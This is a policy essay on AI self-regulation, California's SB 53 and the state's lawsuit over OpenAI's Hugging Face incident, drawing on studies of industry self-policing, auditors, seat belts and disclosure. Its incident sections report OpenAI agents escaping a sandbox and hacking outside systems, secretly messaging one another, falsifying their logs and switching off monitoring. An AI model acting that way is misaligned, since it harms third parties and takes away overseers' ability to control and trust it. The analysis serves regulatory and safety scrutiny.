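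| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for putting technical safety controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check progress |

Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap or named an auditor, but the quality of the work will be harder to judge. The companies write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had staff working on model safety, so they could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing group.

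It is less clear who will check that the companies keep to the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies can warn the government about hacks and other failures. The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but it has not said what the penalty would be. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, and that period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last date.

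Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Chemical companies tried something similar in the 1980s, and researchers have since measured its effects.

### What Responsible Care did to pollution and accidents

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 and 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, introduced Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to neighbours. For years the association relied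 on members to assess their own progress, and it had no explicit penalties for those that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared emissions from plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and adjusted for plant size and type. Emissions fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than nonmembers and, if anything, improved more slowly.

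Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimating that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Such estimates depend on how well the researchers matched plants, because companies that joined may have differed in ways the data don't record. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution.

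The same two economists got a very different result for safety in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that membership made accidents about two-thirds less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own equipment and kill its own workers, whereas much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on people nearby. The codes may have given managers useful advice on preventing accidents they already wanted to avoid.

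If that explanation holds for AI, companies should be best at keeping promises when breaking them would hurt the company itself. Stolen model weights or a model attacking someone else's servers would do that, so shared advice on security might work without much enforcement. The low scores for protecting weights don't contradict this, since they measured what companies disclosed, not how secure the weights were. If a company helped novices make weapons or encouraged a general race, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, as with pollution.

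### When self-policing changes conduct

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when a commitment to self-policing improved compliance. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were much less likely to follow through.

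Short and Toffel use companies' motives to explain the apparent conflict between the findings on threats and inspections. A company that volunteers because it wants to comply will do the work, and regular inspections help keep it to its commitments, but one that volunteers because an official has threatened it may do only enough to end the threat.

AI companies meet these conditions only in part, and inspection is the weakest of them. The US government has agreements to test some models, but no federal agency inspects developers as the EPA inspects factories. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but it has few safety staff for the number of developers it covers. Developers that sell nothing in Europe may not face even that oversight, which matters because Short and Toffel found that scrutiny of competitors also affects whether companies keep their promises.

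The 2023 and Seoul commitments come closer to meeting the condition on threats, because companies faced no punishment for refusing to sign. The accord is harder to classify. Trump threatened no new law, but three signatories had just disclosed incidents and needed to show they were responding. Companies under that kind of pressure might do the minimum.

Companies' records are also mixed. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies that look for failures and disclose them also appear worse than those that don't look. The EPA's discount is therefore a useful model, since it rewards companies for reporting their own violations while leaving the underlying rule in force.

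The companies Short and Toffel studied promised to find breaches of the Clean Air Act, which already limited their emissions and let the EPA punish them. Most American AI promises are not backed by any legal limit on risk, which is the main difference between the two cases. An AI company that polices itself carefully can therefore report that it followed its own standards, but not that it stayed within limits someone else had set.

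The accord's auditors could supply some of the missing inspection, depending on who hires them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that under this system the auditors reported 7 percent of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when about 59 percent were. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

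Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Before the auditors begin work, the task force could instead assign them to companies, pay them from a fund that all six companies contribute to, and have government evaluators repeat a sample of their tests.

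## What happened when California's frontier AI law met its first serious incident?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned several of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. That July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a state official said the incident did not meet the act's threshold for reporting. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on two older laws that are not specific to AI.

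### What the act requires

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have a few of the duties, but the act's fines apply only to large ones.

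Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

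A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models used only inside the company. The developer must follow the thresholds and safeguards it chose, but may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch".

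When it releases a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

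Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Breaking any of these rules carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models.

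SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. The term covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Under SB 53, an engineer in another department who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and might have little protection if the danger broke no law.

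### Why the state said OpenAI had nothing to report

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. About 700 AI agents had taken part over roughly two and a half days. At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

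The act defines a critical safety incident in four parts, and an event has to fit only one of them.

| Part of the definition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | An unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the listed routes, but no known harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
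| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known deaths or injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly: agents faked some of their activity logs |

The first three parts clearly don't apply. The fourth is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. In late August, after Snow had spoken, an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

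The fact that OpenAI's models were taking a test may not excuse the company from reporting the incident. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth part of the act's definition of a critical safety incident, and it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A hacking test invites a model to get around computer defences, but it doesn't obviously invite the model to falsify its developer's records.

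The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to settle. The act lists three routes to catastrophe, and one group of models took two of them here: an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But the agents seem to have acted only to get the answers to the test, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The act doesn't define how much extra risk is "material". The developer decides first whether to report, and it has little reason to decide against itself when in doubt.

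The emergency office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the act fairly, but this incident was far from routine. Three of the four parts of California's definition apply only after an injury or a catastrophe, when a report can help only with later incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

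Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no company's models had reached the act's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In July he had still defended SB 53 to KQED as a strong law, but one that needed further work.

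### What a report would have added

A report might not have told the public much about the Hugging Face incident. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined figures each year, starting in January 2027. By contrast, California companies that lose customers' personal data generally have to tell the customers. OpenAI itself announced the incident five days after Hugging Face did.

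The more serious loss was information about incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the others may have been minor, but a regulator that received brief reports of every incident could judge their severity and see whether they were becoming more frequent.

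A later discovery fits the fourth part of the definition better than the Hugging Face incident does. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, the only remaining question would be whether it increased risk. OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the law worked in this case.

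Besides its reporting rule, SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and this duty had already led to disputes. In February 2026 The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September the group made a second allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

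Either allegation, if correct, could lead to a fine under SB 53. A missing document is much easier to prove than "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act therefore gave outsiders something to check, and they were doing so in February, within weeks of its taking effect.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53. In August 2025, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The final act goes only a small way towards this, letting the emergency office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least roughly as strict. A developer cannot comply just by signing a voluntary code.

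A year later, and a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for more regulation. On 21 August 2026 it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

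These proposals concern the stage at which OpenAI's own controls failed, so they are more relevant than another document published at release would be. They could also burden competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and need a lot of computing power. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, points out a large company may be able to absorb such costs when its rivals can't. The request might also improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors.

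How much this would hurt rivals depends on which companies the amendment covers. If it kept the $500 million revenue threshold, the burden would fall on companies such as Google and Meta, which can afford it. If it covered every frontier developer, or lowered the computing threshold, Kimura would have more reason to worry. OpenAI's motives are hard to separate because a company that has already paid for safeguards gains when its rivals must pay too, whether it cares about safety, market share or both.

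Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in July, though legislators can still change it.

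### The subpoena and the lawsuit

In August, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office notice *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's notice *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

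Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, on 16 November. The suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as polluting a town's air. The state argues that uncontrolled agents endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

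The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it removed their safeguards for experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

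Bonta rejected the idea that rogue machines were to blame. At a press conference, he compared the case to one involving a car or a toy and said the same rule applied: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

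The objection that the state singled out OpenAI has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the state has not sued them over it. Four days before the state sued OpenAI, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But the fact that other companies had similar problems is no defence to the charge that OpenAI misled people about how it handled its own. The court has yet to rule on any of these claims.

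The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, and return the money and profits it gained through them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who received one. Either way, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the penalty.

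### Did SB 53 help the state's case?

These events make SB 53 look symbolic. California had passed an act about this kind of danger, the danger appeared within seven months, and the act did not require a report. The state then investigated with an ordinary subpoena and sued under laws it could have used without SB 53. The count of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told the attorney general's investigators.

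A defender of SB 53 could answer that transparency laws work indirectly. Bonta's case depends partly on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did, and SB 53 requires companies to publish such promises.

The complaint gives this defence only limited support. Its title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the opening paragraphs, which summarise the state's case, don't name SB 53. They refer to assurances and warnings OpenAI has given over nearly a decade, starting long before the act existed. The act also didn't create OpenAI's framework, which the company had published voluntarily. The legislature noted in the act's findings that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers.

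SB 53 could still help the state as the case goes on. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another statute, so the state could try to use a breach of SB 53 to prove a breach of the older law. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements also fits the allegations fairly well, and its maximum fine is $1 million, compared with $2,500 under the older law. But the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and provides only for fines. The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change what it does.

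The lawsuit makes another advantage of requiring companies to publish more important. If courts punish companies for breaking safety promises, the easiest response is to promise less, but SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish something. A developer could still write a framework too vague for anyone to prove a breach, so a stricter rule about what a framework must contain would also strengthen lawsuits under the older laws.

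The response to this incident relied almost entirely on general law. SB 53 at least allowed this, because it states that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing rights or remedies. If legislators had sought companies' support by offering immunity from other claims to those that published a framework, Bonta might have had no case to bring.

General law, however, is a slow and uncertain substitute. The state sued four months after the incident, and only because the incident had become public. A judge who has never dealt with AI agents will have to decide what adequate containment means without a statutory standard. OpenAI could also win, in which case neither California's frontier AI law nor its general law would have covered the incident.

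### Two new laws on auditors

The state would have known more if someone independent had been checking OpenAI's tests. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, described in a later analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final act dropped them and requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators.

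In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 set up a public register of AI auditors, rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI developers. Under the 2025 version, certification would also have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries.

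A register makes it harder for a company to present an unqualified friend's work as an audit, but it doesn't by itself require an audit. The original idea behind SB 813 gives companies a reason to seek certification. However, a court might accept the certificate without asking whether the developer's safeguards worked, a risk Lauren Edelman found in employment law. This kind of legal advantage would be safer if the injured person could still challenge the certificate with evidence of what the company did.

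The outside review of the Hugging Face incident illustrates that auditors also need access. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the reviewers had done a good job but had said nothing about failures in how OpenAI was run. They could hardly have done so on those terms, and neither could a registered auditor who accepted them.

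## Does the appearance of regulation encourage riskier use and release?

A weak law can mislead people into believing that someone has dealt with the danger, so they might use AI more freely or release it sooner. In the earlier hypothetical example, even a modest rise in deployment cancelled a weak law's benefit. Similarly, OpenAI let outsiders review the Hugging Face incident only on restricted terms, so anyone who heard just that experts had reviewed it could have come away too confident.

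Users, companies that deploy AI, and developers would probably react to the appearance of regulation for different reasons. A user can't usually inspect a model and may have little evidence of its safety except an official-looking mark. A hospital or bank can ask the seller for test results, but it may buy a certified product because the certificate protects it from blame. A developer knows more about its model than the legislature does, so a law is unlikely to convince it that a dangerous model is safe. The law might still convince it that releasing the model is acceptable once it has done the paperwork.

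### Seat belts and careless drivers

Economists have debated since the 1970s whether safety rules encourage riskier behaviour, beginning with cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. This can be a reasonable response, because driving faster saves time and a safer car reduces the driver's risk of dying at a given speed. Pedestrians and cyclists then bear some of the risk from the faster driving.

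A chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with Peltzman's most confident result, that car safety rules had "not affected the highway death rate". On this account, fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, from the end of 1975, makes the milder claim that the evidence fitted "some increase in driver risk-taking".

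Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research finding that seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Peltzman had used trends in published death totals, which reflect other changes on the roads as well as the regulations. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it.

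Seat belts protect their wearers so well that more careless driving would be unlikely to cancel the benefit. Laboratory studies suggest that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of front-seat passenger deaths in crashes. At 45 percent, people who started wearing belts would have to crash about 82 percent more often to be as likely to die as before (1 ÷ 0.55 is about 1.82). Belts don't protect people outside the car, so a rise in deaths among them would be the clearest sign of more careless driving.

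In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav tested whether belt laws lead people to drive less carefully, an effect called risk compensation. American states made belts compulsory at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, and the study covers every state from 1983 to 1997. Comparing belt use with deaths would mislead, because people buckle up more when driving is dangerous, which can make belts seem to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the new laws predicted. They found that belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars, and estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year overall. When they didn't make this correction, they could reproduce some earlier findings of risk compensation.

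Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, had smaller effects that varied with the method. Deaths outside cars mostly didn't change under either kind of law. But when populous states were given more weight, moving from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four calculations. In the original study, about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with roughly 35,000 inside them, so a small effect on deaths outside cars would be hard to detect.

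Risk compensation therefore seems possible but small where the protection is real. A seat belt that wasn't bolted to the car would save no one, so any faster driving it encouraged would only add deaths. A symbolic safety law is more like that belt, so it could be worse than no law even if it reassured people only slightly.

### What people think a label promises

A privacy policy discloses what a company does with people's data, which may include selling it. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compared six surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. In each survey, between 54 and 73 percent of those who gave an answer thought that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information without asking.

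Those figures leave out people who weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don’t know what a privacy policy is* includes people who didn't answer, and reports that 52 percent got it wrong and 44 percent got it right. In a 2023 survey by the Annenberg School for Communication, 56 percent of American adults still didn't understand the term "privacy policy".

People who misread the label were also more likely to agree that existing laws and company practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well. In both 2009 and 2012, 62 percent of them agreed, compared with 44 percent in 2009 and 40 percent in 2012 among people who understood the label. The surveys can't show that the label caused this difference, since someone who trusts companies in general might give both answers. But the pattern is what one would expect if a reassuring name made people less keen on further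 rules.

Turow and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, should let companies use the phrase "privacy policy" only if they don't share data without permission. Other companies could call the document something like "what we do with your information". A legislature could treat AI safety claims the same way, for instance by reserving the words "independently audited" for developers that gave an auditor full access to their models and records.

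People can also assume that the law protects them when no label suggests it. In 2015, according to the ACLU of Florida, 62 percent of Americans didn't know that an online shop may legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day. This somewhat weakens Newsom's warning that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. If many people already suppose that someone checks AI models, vetoing a bill doesn't remove that false sense of security, and passing one may add little to it.

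### When control makes people share more

Misreading a label matters more if the mistake changes what people do. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested the related question of whether people reveal more about themselves when they feel in control. They asked 132 students to answer up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half.

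Students in the second group had less control over what would appear, but their profiles were only half as likely to be published. They still answered fewer of the intrusive questions, 61.5 percent against 80.8 percent in the group whose profiles were certain to appear. The gap was widest on these questions, and both groups wrote about as much when a question asked for a longer answer. This suggests that the second group held back out of worry rather than because they saw less point in filling in a profile that might never go online.

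In another of the experiments, 134 students answered ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. For some of them, answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to give permission, and these students let the researchers publish more. Everyone who had a single box for all the answers ticked it. The researchers also asked some of these students for permission to publish their sex, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify, and all of them agreed.

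The students controlled whether their answers became public, but not what anyone did with them afterwards. Some rights under AI and privacy laws give people similarly partial control. A person who can stop a chatbot company from training on their conversations may tell the chatbot more, although the company still stores what they write and someone could steal it. The experiments measured only what students disclosed on a survey, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much disclosure is too much. They also compare their results with the effects of seat belts, which they say increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Cohen and Einav's evidence doesn't support that comparison, but the experiments don't depend on it.

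### Who pays for a trust seal

A company choosing software may rely on a certificate instead of doing its own checks. How safe that is depends partly on which sellers seek certificates. In the early years of online shopping, private bodies sold websites seals meant to show visitors that a site was trustworthy. The FTC endorsed these seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. The best-known provider, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites told it about themselves.

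*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without trust seals among about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to each site with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the site offered and scanned them for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy (50 of 924), against 2.5 percent of the sites without one. The difference remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

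A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In Edelman's data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites carried TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made visitors trust a site slightly less. Edelman attributes this to lax checking, which made the seal easy for untrustworthy sites to get. Users had sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to require a member to change anything.

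TRUSTe disputed the findings, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites untrustworthy. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe had a point, because its rules covered what a site did with personal data and set no limits on junk mail or spyware. A site could deserve its seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would have misunderstood what it covered, much like people who misread the words "privacy policy".

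A rival seal called BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and SiteAdvisor rated only three of its 287 sites untrustworthy, about 1 percent. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance, but BBBOnLine showed no sign of TRUSTe's problem. BBBOnLine was slow and small, though, and it later stopped accepting applicants. Careful certification costs more, and a private certifier paid by its members has little reason to offer it.

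The study shows that worse websites were more likely to have a seal, but not that having one made any website behave worse. A voluntary certificate for AI developers, like the one originally proposed in California's SB 813, could attract worse developers in the same way if it were easy to get. A legal duty that applies to every developer above a size threshold avoids this problem because those developers can't choose whether it covers them.

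### Disclosure as permission

Developers themselves might feel freer to take risks once they have disclosed them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found this reaction among people giving advice. In the experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in detail, students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar briefly from about a metre away and received advice from other students who had examined it closely. The experimenters paid the guessers for accuracy, and paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. Only some of the guessers learned that their adviser gained from a high guess.

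| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice |
|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 |
| A high guess, without telling the guesser | $20.16 |
| A high guess, with the guesser told | $24.16 |

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers helped people guess the value of jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. When their interest was secret, advisers paid for high guesses gave estimates about $3.70 higher than advisers paid for accurate ones. When it was disclosed, their estimates were about $7.70 higher. Guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and guessers earned less.

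Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate more for two reasons. They may be compensating for a listener who is now on guard, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they gave fair warning, an effect called moral licensing. In a later experiment, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

Warnings may do little for the person who receives them, either. Cain describes another test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, and others read only a vague notice that it might have. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. The line under a chatbot's reply saying that it may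 contain mistakes most resembles the vague notice.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52 percent of people took it if the adviser kept the interest secret, and 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. People told of the interest trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Far fewer followed bad advice when they learned of the interest privately from someone else. Customers might likewise make better use of an AI model's risk assessment if it came from an independent evaluator rather than the salesperson.

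Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that these results carry over to real life, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. They also report that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harmful effects.

Once a company has described a known danger in the transparency report that SB 53 requires, its staff might feel that the danger is acceptable. But unlike the student advisers, the company is also disclosing to rivals, journalists and the state attorney general, and the state can fine it for a materially false statement. Loewenstein and colleagues report that earlier research on subjects such as health warnings found that public disclosure, when it helps, mostly does so by changing what the disclosing company does. Customers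 are unlikely to gain much protection from reading the reports.

### What AI companies and the public have done

None of this research shows a developer releasing a riskier model because of a law, and neither do the best-known cases of companies loosening their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to competitors that might be less careful, which is a complaint about too little regulation. However, companies are unlikely to admit that a weak law made them careless.

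The timing of releases is also weak evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, but competition would explain that equally well.

A better test would use the act's $500 million revenue threshold. Researchers could compare how long companies just above and just below it tested their models, and check whether the difference changed after January 2026. There are few such companies, so the test could detect only a large effect. Even then, a change might reflect legal calculations rather than a false sense of safety. In the mathematical model by Laufer and colleagues, for example, the first company cuts its spending on safety because the law makes the second company responsible, and neither misjudges the risk.

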